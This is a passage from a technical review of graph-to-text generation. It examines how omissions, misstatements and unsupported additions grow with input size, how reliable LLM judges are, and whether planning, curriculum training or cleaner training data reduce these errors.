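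| T5-large | 4.6 / 0.9 | 12.6 / 5.4 | 21.5 / 13.2 | 23.7 / 22.3 | 30.9 / 34.3 | 22.2 / 28.9 |
| T5-Gemma2 | 4.6 / 0.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 27.2 / 14.0 | 34.2 / 20.1 | 40.0 / 35.5 | 55.6 / 40.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.0 / 0.0 | 4.9 / 2.0 | 6.0 / 2.8 | 5.5 / 3.6 | 5.3 / 6.4 | 2.2 / 2.2 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 3.7 / 0.4 | 8.0 / 2.3 | 12.4 / 5.2 | 12.1 / 4.4 | 13.2 / 6.0 | 17.8 / 8.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.7 / 0.2 | 4.3 / 2.0 | 10.1 / 2.6 | 11.8 / 3.3 | 11.3 / 5.3 | 20.0 / 2.2 |
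| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2.6 / 0.0 | 8.0 / 1.4 | 10.6 / 4.1 | 11.3 / 4.7 | 12.5 / 6.8 | 8.9 / 6.7 |

Errors increase with graph size for all six systems, but much more for the two fine-tuned ones. Between graphs of one or two triples and graphs of four or more, faithfulness failures rose from 8% to 26% of texts for T5-large and from 9% to 38% for T5-Gemma2. The share of texts with a missing triple rose from 3% to 27% for both. For the four prompted models, combining the table's columns in the same way, faithfulness failures rose from 3–6% to 5–13% and missing triples from about 1% to 4–6%. In the last column, two or three texts change a figure by around 5 points.

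The second judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, flagged fewer failures, but the contrast between systems was the same. On graphs of four or more triples, it flagged faithfulness failures at rates of 19% for T5-large, 29% for T5-Gemma2 and 3–6% for the prompted models. BLEU ranks the systems differently. T5-large had the highest BLEU of the six on this test set, at 58.6, while Gemma-4-31B, which had the fewest faithfulness failures, scored 53.7.

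The figures for missing triples are well supported by human labels. One researcher checked 220 texts, two for each of 110 graphs, one by T5-large and one by Nemotron-3-Ultra. A second researcher reviewed the disputed verdicts. T5-large left out at least one triple in 11 of its 110 texts, mostly on graphs with four or more triples. DeepSeek flagged 10 of these texts and GLM flagged 9, and the missing triples they listed matched the human labels. Nemotron-3-Ultra left out a triple once, and both judges flagged it. DeepSeek also reported missing triples in six other T5-large texts, where the fact was usually present but wrong or lacking a qualifier.

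An automatic score supports the same conclusion. *On Reducing Factual Hallucinations in Graph-to-Text Generation using Large Language Models* (Iarosh, Panchenko and Salnikov, 2025) uses AlignScore, in which a trained model estimates whether two texts agree in content. Scores for four prompted models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, stayed stable as inputs grew from one triple to seven. P2, the fine-tuned system that won the 2020 WebNLG competition, lost more than half of its score at seven triples. However, P2 averaged only 0.15 over the whole test set, against 0.88 to 0.95 for the prompted models. That is implausibly low for a system that gets most facts right in the paper's examples, so the size of its fall is doubtful.

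These results don't show that fine-tuning itself makes models worse on large inputs. T5-large is much older than the four prompted models, and T5-Gemma2 has two halves of 4 billion parameters each, while Nemotron-3-Ultra has 550 billion. A fair test would compare the same recent model with and without fine-tuning.

### Errors per text and errors per fact

Each additional fact in a text is another chance for an error, so the share of texts with an error should rise with size even if the model handles every fact equally well. If every fact has the same probability p of being wrong or missing, and errors are independent, a text with n facts has at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 5%, that probability is 5% for one fact, 23% for five and 40% for ten.

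A constant error rate per fact, as this formula assumes, would produce most of the observed rise in failures. T5-large had faithfulness failures in 8% of texts from graphs with one or two triples. If those graphs average 1.5 triples, p is about 5.4%, and the formula predicts failures in 24% of texts with five triples. The observed rate for four or more triples is 26%.

For missing triples, the same calculation gives far too low an error rate. A rate of 3% at 1.5 triples implies that each triple has about a 2% chance of being dropped, which predicts a rate of 10% at five triples, but the observed rate was 27%. T5-large must have become more likely to drop any given triple as the graph grew.

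The sizes of 1.5 and 5 are approximate. The real averages are about 1.4 for the smaller group and just over 4.5 for the larger, which changes the two predictions to 23% and 9%. A better method is to apply the formula separately at each size. The table below shows the per-fact rates, in percent, that would produce DeepSeek's verdicts. For the prompted models, it uses the average of their four failure rates:

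| Triples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness failure, T5-large | 4.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| Faithfulness failure, T5-Gemma2 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 9.7 |
| Faithfulness failure, prompted models | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Missing triple, T5-large | 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 8.1 |
| Missing triple, T5-Gemma2 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 8.4 |
| Missing triple, prompted models | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

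For both fine-tuned systems, the per-fact rate of faithfulness failures levels off by three triples, but the per-fact omission rate rises about threefold between two and five triples. Omission rates at one triple are a special case, because a text that omits its only fact has almost no content. For the prompted models, the per-fact omission rate stays near 1% from two triples onward, and the rate of faithfulness failures falls slightly. Their errors per text grow over this range because there are more facts, with no sign that each fact becomes harder to express correctly.

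Axelsson and Skantze's labels show that ChatGPT omitted or misstated 61 of 1,470 triples, a per-fact error rate of 4.1%. By the formula, about a quarter of its seven-triple texts should have at least one such error, before counting texts with added information.

One assumption behind these calculations is that errors are independent. They may not be, since a model that misreads a graph can get several facts wrong at once. If errors cluster in a few texts, the formula gives a per-fact rate that is too low. The average T5-large text described 95.6% of its triples according to DeepSeek, so 4.4% were missing. The per-fact omission rates in the table, weighted by the number of graphs, give about 4.2%, which is close enough to show that omissions cluster only a little.

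The formula also treats all facts as equally difficult, though larger graphs could contain harder ones. Topics absent from the training data are one possible source of difficulty, but they are less common among the larger graphs in this test set. Subtracting the 971 graphs on familiar topics from the full set shows that unfamiliar topics make up 51% of the graphs with one or two triples and 39% of those with five to seven. Topic therefore cannot explain the rise, and may hide some of it.

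Repeated relations are a more promising explanation. Iarosh and colleagues found that P2's AlignScore was 24% lower on graphs where several triples had the same subject and relation but different objects. In one example, an album had two record labels, Polydor Records and Universal Music Group, and P2 wrote that one label had signed the album to the other. A graph needs at least two triples to contain such a pair, and larger graphs have more chances to contain one. Nobody has checked whether this accounts for the omissions of T5-large and T5-Gemma2.

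### Added details that the judges miss

The formula fits omissions better than it fits faithfulness failures, because a faithfulness failure can also be an addition, which does not correspond to any input fact. The model judges performed worst on additions.

Priyanka and colleagues found faithfulness problems in 14 of T5-large's 110 human-labeled texts and 9 of Nemotron-3-Ultra's 110, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ten of T5-large's texts had altered names or wrong relations, and three had unsupported elaboration, the paper's term for plausible fabrications. (These counts add up to 13, one short of the total.) All nine of Nemotron-3-Ultra's problems were unsupported elaborations.

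DeepSeek detected all ten of the altered names and wrong relations, and GLM detected eight. The judges flagged only one of the twelve elaborations, although their instructions included an example of this error, in which the graph gives a book's country as the United States and the text adds that the book was published in English. Over the full test set, the judges caught some elaborations that replaced a relation with a more specific one, such as "official language" for "language" or "county seat" for "largest city".

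*XQDT* (Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent, 2026) describes a difference between the tasks that helps explain this. A judge can find an omission by looking for each triple in the text. To find an unsupported claim, it has to break the text into separate claims and notice that one has no matching triple. It may also miss an unsupported claim that is plausible. For example, a judge that has learned that most American books are in English may accept a sentence saying that an American book is in English, even when the input doesn't give the book's language.

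Their own test used matching pairs of graphs and texts from WebNLG, into which they introduced errors, for instance by deleting a triple from the graph so that the text now said too much. They scored how well models identified the errors using F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed errors and false alarms. With a prompt alone, GPT-5.1 scored 82 on omitted facts and 78 on incorrect ones, but only 18 on additions. Part of the gap may come from wording, because the judge had to write out each added fact as a triple and had no input triple to copy the relation's name from. Fine-tuned models scored up to 82 on additions, but they had trained on errors made by the same method, and natural elaborations may be harder to spot.

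The errors that the judges miss affect the comparison between fine-tuned and prompted systems. On the 110 graphs, DeepSeek flagged 21 of T5-large's texts and 6 of Nemotron-3-Ultra's, which makes T5-large look more than three times as unreliable. The human counts, 14 and 9, are much closer. Priyanka and colleagues therefore recommend reading the judges' faithfulness results only as rates of contradictions and altered names. The prompted models are clearly better on that measure and on omissions.

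It also leaves the effect of input size on the prompted models partly unknown. Nine elaborations in 110 texts is a rate of about 8%, which is about as large as the 7-point rise in Nemotron-3-Ultra's flagged failures between small and large graphs (from 5% to 12%). The paper does not sort the elaborations by graph size. Priyanka and colleagues expect elaboration to become more common as graphs grow, in which case a full count would make the rise in failures steeper. But He and colleagues suspected that models invent details mainly when they have few facts to work with, which would make the rise flatter. Labeling a few hundred more texts, spread evenly over the graph sizes, could settle the question.

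The human labels may be biased toward the judges, because the second researcher could see the judges' explanations when reviewing disputed verdicts. Another human check, reported in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025), found a much bigger difference between fine-tuned and prompted models. Six experts examined outputs for 100 random WebNLG graphs and found unsupported facts in 40% of texts by a fine-tuned BART model and 5% of those by a prompted Llama 3.3. They found omissions in 25% and 6%, respectively.

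People also disagree about what counts as an addition. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) had three annotators mark errors in texts written from several kinds of structured data. The annotators' agreement was high on incorrect facts (0.81, where 1 is perfect) but much lower on statements they could not check against the input. Differences in definition may therefore explain some of the variation between studies of fabrication.

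### Judges that disagree about the effect of size

Both judges in the WebNLG study found that larger graphs led to more errors, though one judge was stricter than the other. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026), the judges disagreed about whether some models got worse at all.

They built 2,847 inputs of one to nine triples from questions about Czech and Slovak local knowledge, which models are less likely to have memorized. Nine models with downloadable weights then turned each input into text in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language of eastern Germany. Two judges, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview and Kimi K3, rated every text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, with deductions for both omissions and unsupported claims. Average ratings for five of the models, and for all nine together, were:

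| Model | DeepSeek: 1 / 2–3 / 4–9 triples | Kimi: 1 / 2–3 / 4–9 triples |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.95 / 4.75 / 4.66 | 4.95 / 4.96 / 4.96 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.92 / 4.64 / 4.52 | 4.94 / 4.93 / 4.93 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 4.94 / 4.72 / 4.60 | 4.95 / 4.89 / 4.81 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.73 / 4.24 / 4.00 | 4.67 / 4.41 / 4.21 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.78 / 3.35 / 3.12 | 3.69 / 3.44 / 3.25 |
| All nine models | 4.56 / 4.24 / 4.10 | 4.53 / 4.45 / 4.36 |

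As inputs grew, both judges' ratings clearly declined for small models such as Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 4 E4B, but the judges disagreed about the strongest models. DeepSeek's ratings of gpt-oss-120b fell from 4.95 to 4.66, while Kimi's stayed at 4.95 to 4.96. The difference cannot come from one judge being uniformly stricter, because their average ratings were nearly the same for texts from a single triple and diverged on larger inputs.

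Kimi agreed with human ratings more closely than DeepSeek did. Kochelka and colleagues rated 540 texts while developing the judges' instructions and another 108 afterward. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts large differences more heavily than small ones. A score of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kimi scored 0.71 on both sets. DeepSeek scored 0.56 on the first set and 0.35 on the second, even though the researchers had tuned the instructions on DeepSeek. Claude Opus 5 agreed most closely with the human ratings (0.78 and 0.76) but was too expensive to run on all 102,492 texts.

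The large models may still have been affected, despite Kimi's flat curve. Kimi's ratings were 0.16 to 0.35 points higher than the human annotators', depending on the type of input, and an average of 4.96 leaves almost no room to show differences. The paper also doesn't report agreement with humans by number of triples, so Kimi's ratings may become too high on larger inputs, or DeepSeek's too low. And if a judge deducts points according to the share of facts that are wrong, a constant per-fact error rate produces a flat rating, even though more of the texts contain a mistake as inputs grow.

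The judges also labeled each error by type, and their disagreement may again be partly about additions. For the two largest models, DeepSeek flagged unsupported information in 3% to 11% of texts, depending on how plausible the model had rated the input, while Kimi flagged it in less than 1%. Both judges flagged missing facts in 0.5% of texts or fewer.

The experiment mainly tested whether models make more mistakes when the input contradicts what they have learned. The researchers altered the factual inputs in two ways, making a contradictory version with real names and values swapped in at random and a fictional version with invented ones. The effect was weak. Kimi's average score was 0.05 points lower for contradictory inputs than for factual ones, and 0.03 lower for fictional ones. Its average across all nine models fell by 0.17 from inputs of one triple to inputs of four to nine, so size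 had more effect than plausibility. Telling the models to treat the triples as authoritative made almost no difference.

In a few clear cases, models wrote what they had learned instead of what was in the input. Given a false date of 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620. If DeepSeek had been the only judge, however, the effect of contradictory inputs would have looked more than three times as large, at 0.18 points. Axelsson and Skantze had also compared factual, contradictory and fictional graphs, and ChatGPT stated 471, 470 and 468 of 490 triples correctly, respectively. The types of error differed more, as ChatGPT misstated 17 triples and omitted 2 with factual graphs, but misstated 9 and omitted 13 with fictional ones.

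*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026) recommends comparing a model judge with human labels separately for each quality it rates. Results from Kochelka and colleagues suggest also doing this for each range of input sizes. A judge can agree reasonably well with people on average and still have a bias that grows with input size, which would look just like a decline in text quality.

### Tables, forecasts and other longer inputs

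WebNLG stops at seven triples, and even the Czech and Slovak inputs stop at nine. Song and colleagues tested much longer structured inputs, taken from public data services. Because these inputs have no reference texts, they used GPT-5.1 as a judge to count the errors in each text, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as a second judge. GPT-5.1's rankings of the systems correlated above 0.9 with those of human annotators. The average number of errors per text for three models with no extra training was:

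| Input | Average tokens | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about an entity | 122 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Ice hockey game | 335 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.38 |
| Phone specifications | 1,280 | 1.05 | 0.49 | 1.22 |
| Weather forecast | 3,294 | 0.76 | 2.53 | 6.10 |
| Health statistics over time | 3,742 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 2.11 |

All three models made the fewest errors on the shortest inputs, but among the longer inputs, length predicted errors poorly. Both Qwen models made more than twice as many errors on weather forecasts as on the slightly longer health statistics, and GPT-4.1 did worst on phone specifications. The tasks also differ in ways other than length. A chart caption can describe one overall trend in hundreds of values, whereas a forecast has to combine many different measurements over several days. Most of these tasks also ask for a summary, so the model can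 choose which facts to include and avoid some errors by saying less. The error counts therefore don't show how the WebNLG curves would continue for larger inputs, because WebNLG requires the text to state every fact.

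## Experiments that change how the model plans or is trained

Researchers most often attribute the errors that come with larger inputs to poor content planning or to fabrication that pads out a thin set of facts. Error counts sorted by input size are compatible with both. Experiments that change planning or training are more informative because each explanation implies a different result. If poor planning causes the errors, help with planning should reduce them, especially on large graphs, since a graph with one triple needs no plan. If models learn from their training texts to add unsupported details, training on cleaner texts should reduce these additions.

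### Planning as a separate step

Content planning means selecting the facts to state, ordering them, grouping them into sentences and phrasing each one. Selection is trivial in graph-to-text generation because the text must include every triple. *A Comparative Analysis of Conversational Large Language Models in Knowledge-Based Text Generation* (Schneider, Klettner and colleagues, 2024) lists similar subtasks for WebNLG and points out that a large language model handles all of them in a single pass. The model's output therefore doesn't show which subtask went wrong.

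Older systems often made the plan explicit. DualEnc (2020) had a planner that picked one unused triple at a time until none remained, and a separate component that wrote the text. *Towards Improving Interpretability of Language Model Generation* (2025) describes a system that also builds its plan one triple at a time. The probability of choosing a triple depends on the whole input and on the triples already in the plan. A language model then writes from the finished plan. The plan can leave triples out, which is useful when the input is a large background graph and the output is a short reply in a dialogue.

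*Bi-Directional Multi-Granularity Generation Framework for Knowledge Graph-to-Text with Large Language Model* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied planning to a language model by having it describe large graphs in several steps. The paper starts from a grouping error that a baseline model made when given six triples about Aarhus University and Denmark. The model wrote that Denmark's monarch had its headquarters in Brussels, because it had put the European University Association's headquarters in the wrong sentence.

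To prevent such errors, they fine-tuned Flan-T5, a language model from Google, to name the triples needed for one sentence, write that sentence, and repeat until it had covered the graph. The model then merges its sentences into a final text, and only this final text is scored. They also trained the model to state the relation between two entities after reading the text.

With the 3-billion-parameter version, the full method scored 68.75 BLEU on WebNLG, compared with 67.56 for ordinary fine-tuning. Removing the sentence-by-sentence stage lowered the score by 0.7 points. The choice of base model mattered far more, since Flan-T5 without any explicit plan scored 5.4 points higher than an earlier system with a planning component.

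The average gain of 0.7 points could understate the benefit on large graphs, because the method cannot help when one sentence is enough. About 40% of the WebNLG graphs in the 2020 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues had one-sentence texts. If the proportion is similar here and the whole gain came from the other graphs, the gain on those would be about 1.2 points. That is still small compared with the fall of 14 points or more that several systems show between the smallest and largest WebNLG graphs. Du and colleagues do not report scores by graph size, so we cannot check directly whether larger graphs benefit more.

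*Fine-Tuning, Prompting and RAG for Knowledge Graph-to-Russian Text Generation* (Nikiforovskaya, Soto-Martinez and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment that used prompts instead of training. Llama 3.1 8B either wrote a Russian text directly from the graph or wrote up each fact separately and then merged the results. Merging lowered BLEU by 0.6 to 2.5 points on five of six test sets but raised it from 8.80 to 18.16 on the sixth, NG500.

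The paper attributes this result to the NG500 texts, which require little merging of facts, so a series of simple clauses often comes close to the reference. The result therefore may not show that large graphs need a plan, even though NG500 has graphs of up to ten triples. The direct method was also at a disadvantage unrelated to planning. When the researchers chose worked examples with similar relations, direct writing scored 8.47 on NG500 with English examples and 21.51 with Russian ones, which is higher than the score from merging, without any intermediate step.

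Using worked examples to show a model how to organize a graph of a particular size has had little effect. Priyanka and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini with examples that had one triple fewer than the test graph, the same number and one more. This did no better than choosing examples with similar content. In the Russian experiment, examples of matching size changed BLEU by between −1.6 and +0.4 points compared with random ones.

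### PlanGTG and training on explicit plans

The most direct attempt to teach planning is PlanGTG, a training set that He and colleagues built after concluding that models struggle to plan when a graph has many triples. It is based on GraphNarrative, a collection of 8.7 million Wikipedia sentences paired with graphs, from Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2023), *Hallucination Mitigation in Natural Language Generation from Large-Scale Open-Domain Knowledge Graphs*.

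He and colleagues took about 3,000 single-triple pairs, spread over the different relations, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite each text so that it stated only that triple. In one pair, the triple listed Toronto University as C.S. Wright's institution, but the original text mentioned Wright only as an expedition member and placed the physicist McLennan at the university. The rewritten text said only that Wright was affiliated with Toronto University. GPT-3.5 then enlarged each pair step by step, adding a triple connected to the existing graph, updating the text to include it, and marking in a separate call which part of the text stated which triple. Repeating this up to ten triples per pair produced 28,837 training pairs, averaging 5.48 triples and 37.6 words.

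Each pair supports two extra tasks. In reordering, the model first lists the triples in the order the text will state them. In attribution, it puts the number of the matching triple after each statement, which is meant to discourage statements that no triple supports. In an example about Twitter, the model lists four triples in the order 1, 4, 3, 2 and then writes a sentence with those numbers in the same order. The researchers removed the list and the numbers before scoring.

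They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on PlanGTG with different combinations of these tasks and tested it on three benchmarks without training it on them. They also tried three training schedules that move from small graphs to large ones, all without the extra tasks. The scores are BLEU:

| Training of Llama 2 7B | WebNLG 2017 | WebNLG 2020 | DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.32 | 17.45 | 14.14 |
| PlanGTG, plain | 21.13 | 17.62 | 20.45 |
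| With reordering | 10.24 | 9.45 | 9.45 |
| With attribution | 18.41 | 16.10 | 15.84 |
| With both | 28.76 | 20.60 | 21.44 |
| Small to large, one size group at a time | 23.85 | 25.61 | 21.67 |
| Small to large, earlier groups partly mixed in | 25.40 | 27.00 | 25.17 |
| Small to large, all earlier groups kept | 28.47 | 27.82 | 26.99 |

The two tasks together improve on plain training by 7.6 points on WebNLG 2017, which seems to support the planning explanation. However, reordering, the task most like planning, halved the score when used alone. He and colleagues suggest that the model did not learn what the sequence of numbers meant.

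The other scores suggest that the damage was partly to the form of the output. With reordering alone, BLEU on WebNLG 2017 fell by 52%, but METEOR fell by only 10% and chrF++ by 13%. Unlike BLEU, METEOR and chrF++ also measure how much of the reference the output covers, so their smaller drops would be expected if the texts kept most of the right content but had many surplus words. The paper doesn't examine this, so the result is weak evidence either for or against planning.

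The differences between benchmarks are also hard to reconcile with the planning explanation. Graphs with five or more triples make up 17% of the WebNLG 2017 test set, 23% of the 2020 set and 35% of DART, but the extra tasks' gain over plain training is 7.6, 3.0 and 1.0 points respectively. If the extra tasks helped mainly with large graphs, the gain should be largest on DART. The comparison is only suggestive, because the benchmarks differ in other ways too. Sorting the PlanGTG results by number of triples would have been a better test, but the paper does not do this.

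### Training from small graphs to large ones

Changing the order of the training examples worked as well as the planning tasks. The best schedule starts with the smallest graphs and adds the next size group at each stage while keeping the earlier ones. It reached 28.47 BLEU on WebNLG 2017, almost the same as the 28.76 from reordering and attribution combined, and was 7.2 points ahead on WebNLG 2020 and 5.6 points ahead on DART. Its chrF++ scores were higher on all three benchmarks. The planning tasks scored slightly higher only on BARTScore, which uses a language model to compare the output with the reference.

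A model can therefore get most or all of the improvement without producing a plan. It might still have learned to plan internally, since practice on two triples could prepare it for three. A simpler possibility is that the model benefits from extra training on small graphs, because a schedule that keeps the earlier groups repeats them at every stage. He and colleagues think the schedule that drops earlier groups does worse because the model forgets how to describe simple graphs. If so, part of the benefit of keeping them may be on small inputs, which need the least planning. A control with the same amount of training in random order would help separate these effects.

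Prompt wording is another reason for caution about gains from fine-tuning. In a separate experiment by He and colleagues, Llama 2 without fine-tuning scored between 9 and 23 BLEU on WebNLG 2017, depending on how its instructions were worded. So some of the gain from any fine-tuning may come from learning what form of answer the task requires.

The benefit is also much smaller for a model fine-tuned on the benchmark itself. Llama 2 scored 45.32 BLEU when fine-tuned on WebNLG 2017 alone and 46.35 when trained on PlanGTG first. The gain was 0.6 points on familiar topics and 1.6 on unfamiliar ones.

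He and colleagues also counted errors by hand in texts for 200 WebNLG graphs. The average numbers per text were:

| | Human-written | Llama 2 7B, untrained | Llama 2 7B, PlanGTG with both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated entities | 0.56 | 2.81 | 1.63 |
| Missed entities | 0.08 | 1.95 | 1.27 |
| Fabricated relations | 0.71 | 1.81 | 1.49 |
| Missed relations | 0.07 | 1.77 | 1.12 |

Training on PlanGTG reduced fabricated entities by 42% and missed entities by 35%, so the improvement goes beyond a closer match in wording. In one example, the input gives both New York City and Staten Island as a man's birthplace. The untrained model mentioned them separately, as if they were competing claims, while the trained model grouped them, writing that he was born in Staten Island, New York City.

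The counts compare the full method only with no training, so they can't show how much of the reduction came from planning. They also describe a weak model. WebNLG 2017 test graphs average about 2.9 triples, so missing 1.77 relations per text means leaving out more than half of the input. ChatGPT, by contrast, omitted fewer than 2% of triples in the texts Axelsson and Skantze checked.

Fine-tuning can reduce errors in a weak model even without an explicit planning task. Schneider and colleagues examined low-scoring outputs on WebNLG and found inaccurate content in about 60% of those from the original LLaMA 7B, but in only 17% to 19% after it was fine-tuned on WebNLG. The rate for GPT-3.5, without such training, was 11% to 13%. The fine-tuned model also learned to use about as many sentences as human annotators did for a given number of triples. Its BLEU score still fell as graphs grew, as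 did those of the other three models in the study.

### Models that do not write from left to right

Planning could also be difficult because most language models produce one token after another and cannot revise earlier ones, so a poor opening can make later facts hard to fit in. If that were the main cause of the decline, a model that can fill in a text in any order should do better on large graphs.

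Wang and colleagues tested such a model, the diffusion language model LLaDA. It starts with 128 masked positions. At each step, it predicts a token for every masked position, using the context on both sides, and keeps only the prediction with the highest confidence. It repeats this until no masks remain.

LLaDA fixed entity tokens at 0.39 on average, on a scale from 0 for the first generation step to 1 for the last. It fixed tokens expressing relations at 0.60 and punctuation at 0.63. LLaDA therefore tends to choose the people, places and values in a text before it chooses how to connect them. Another diffusion model, Dream-7B, also began with entities (0.42), although it fixed punctuation slightly before relations. This order resembles planning, and neither model was trained to follow it.

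Fine-tuning LLaDA on WebNLG disrupted the order in which it fixes tokens, because the model began to fix full stops and end-of-text markers very early. This largely settles the number and length of the sentences, so the model has to fit the facts into the remaining space. It drops facts when there is too little space and repeats or invents them when there is too much.

Wang and colleagues corrected this without retraining. At each step, they multiplied the model's confidence in full stops and end markers by a factor below 1, so that these tokens had to wait until the model was less sure of its other options. The table shows when the first full stop appeared and how much of the content LLaDA had fixed by then:

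| | Time of first full stop | Content fixed before it |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.72 | 60.9% |
| After fine-tuning | 0.39 | 17.8% |
| After fine-tuning, factor 0.5 | 0.44 | 64.9% |
| After fine-tuning, factor 0.25 | 0.61 | 89.9% |

With a factor of 0.5, BLEU rose from 44.3 to 53.7, a gain of 9.4 points. However, the paper's comparison of different factors lists a score of 47.2 for the same setting, which would make the gain only 2.9 points. The higher score fits better with the scores by graph size, all of which are at least 50. In Graph-LLaDA, the version with an added graph encoder, the same correction raised BLEU from 31.5 to 49.1 after the first stage of training.

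In one example, the input was four triples about the film *Super Capers*, giving its writer, his year of birth and two actors. Without the correction, Graph-LLaDA wrote one short sentence that named only the actors and garbled both names. With the correction at a factor of 0.25, it stated all four facts but still got one actor's surname wrong.

This is the clearest evidence that a planning failure can lower the quality of a text. The researchers identified a specific decision that the model made too early, delayed it, and got better output from the same trained weights. But they tested the correction only on LLaDA, and the failure involves setting sentence boundaries before writing the content between them, which a left-to-right model cannot do.

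LLaDA can write in any order, but its output still got worse on larger graphs. Without fine-tuning, it had the steepest fall of the six models compared by triple count. Even with fine-tuning and the correction, it lost 13.5 BLEU points between one triple and seven. Writing from left to right therefore cannot be the only cause of the decline. There are no scores by graph size for fine-tuned LLaDA without the correction, so it is unknown whether the early full stops did more harm on larger graphs.

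### Step-by-step reasoning

Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which lets them plan without special training. Most of the evidence on graph size comes from tests that don't use this ability. For instance, Priyanka and colleagues counted errors in models that begin their answers almost immediately.

In one comparison by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3 8B scored 48.35 BLEU on WebNLG 2020 with reasoning on and 25.10 with it off. Elsewhere, however, the paper describes a command that switched reasoning off for this model. The scores by graph size range from about 42 to 59, which fits only the higher overall score, so reasoning was probably on for those scores. If so, Qwen3 lost about 17 points between one triple and six even with reasoning on.

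Planning probably explains only part of the large difference between the two settings. Llama 3.1 8B, which is similar in size and has no reasoning mode, scored 44.5. Qwen3's score of 25 with reasoning off suggests that something else went wrong, such as the format of its answers.

None of these studies varies both reasoning and input size. To show that reasoning helps with planning, researchers would need to run the same model with reasoning on and off at each number of triples, and count omissions and misstatements instead of relying on BLEU.

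### Training texts that say more than the graph

To reduce fabrication, researchers have mainly changed the training data. Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce the reference text when given the graph. Suppose a training graph gives only a man's dates of birth and death, but the paired text adds that he was an actor. The model cannot find the profession in the graph, so training makes it more likely to supply a plausible profession whenever it sees two dates. Shi and colleagues cite such a case from a model trained on TEKGEN, a large set of automatically matched Wikipedia sentences and graphs. Given the birth and death dates of Neff Maiava, a wrestler from American Samoa, the model called him an Albanian actor.

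Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Ontology-Free General-Domain Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation Dataset Synthesis using Large Language Model*, argue that a training text has to contain all the information in its graph and nothing else. Text that leaves out some of the triples may teach a model to omit facts, and text that goes beyond the triples can teach it to add facts that aren't in the graph.

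He and colleagues measured both kinds of mismatch in samples of 200 pairs. The figures are averages per pair, and the row for WebNLG repeats the counts for human-written texts given above:

| Dataset | Unsupported entities | Unsupported relations | Missed entities | Missed relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEKGEN | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| EventNarrative | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| GraphNarrative | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
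| PlanGTG | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| WebNLG 2017 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In every dataset, unsupported content is far more common than missing content. EventNarrative has a high rate of unsupported content despite filtering. *EventNarrative* (2021) reports discarding every sentence that mentions fewer than two entities from the graph, but a sentence that passes this test can still include information that the graph does not contain.

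The figures for WebNLG are surprising because they make it look hardly cleaner than GraphNarrative. Kim and colleagues, however, found much less unsupported text in WebNLG than in TEKGEN and two other automatically matched datasets, GenWiki and LAGRANGE. Five people reviewed 30 pairs from each dataset in their study, and GPT-4o reviewed 1,000. Priyanka and colleagues cite a later version of Kim and colleagues' work, which found that GenWiki's texts left 58.1% of triples unused and that 65.1% of the text could not be guessed from the graph. Shi and colleagues also found that models trained on TEKGEN often fabricate, while models trained on WebNLG rarely do. The annotators working with He and colleagues probably applied a stricter standard, so their counts are more useful for comparing the automatic datasets with one another than for judging WebNLG.

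The mismatch probably also varies with graph size. Kim and colleagues calculated that each additional triple lengthens the training texts by 5.76 words in WebNLG but by only 0.87 to 1.66 words in the three automatically matched datasets. One or two words are seldom enough to state a fact, so in those datasets the texts for small graphs must contain a lot of surplus material, or the texts for large graphs must leave facts out, or both. A model trained on them could learn to add details when it has few facts and to omit facts when it has many. This would produce the pattern that He and colleagues suspected, with fabrication concentrated on small inputs, but nobody has tested this explanation by comparing models trained on clean and noisy pairs at each graph size.

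Several experiments show that cleaner training pairs reduce fabrication overall. Shi and colleagues trimmed the training sentences automatically. For each triple, their method finds the shortest grammatical path between the subject and the object in the sentence. It then keeps only the text from the leftmost word on any of these paths to the rightmost. For example, one sentence describes the program FlyBack as backup software for Linux based on Git, and adds that it is modeled loosely on Apple's Time Machine. The graph doesn't include Apple or Time Machine, so the method cuts that part.

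Trimming raised BLEU by 12 points for models trained on GraphNarrative and by 7 for those trained on TEKGEN. More relevant here, human evaluators found an average of 1.4 fewer fabricated entities and one fewer fabricated relation per text. Trimming can still leave in unsupported details, because it keeps everything between the two ends of the stretch. For example, the trimmed sentence about FlyBack still calls the program open-source, which is not in the graph.

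Cleaning also worked for charts. ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues (*Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization*, 2023) found that the training texts for chart summaries often contain information that the chart lacks. They cleaned the texts with a model that judges whether one statement follows from another, and human evaluators found significantly fewer fabrications in the generated summaries.

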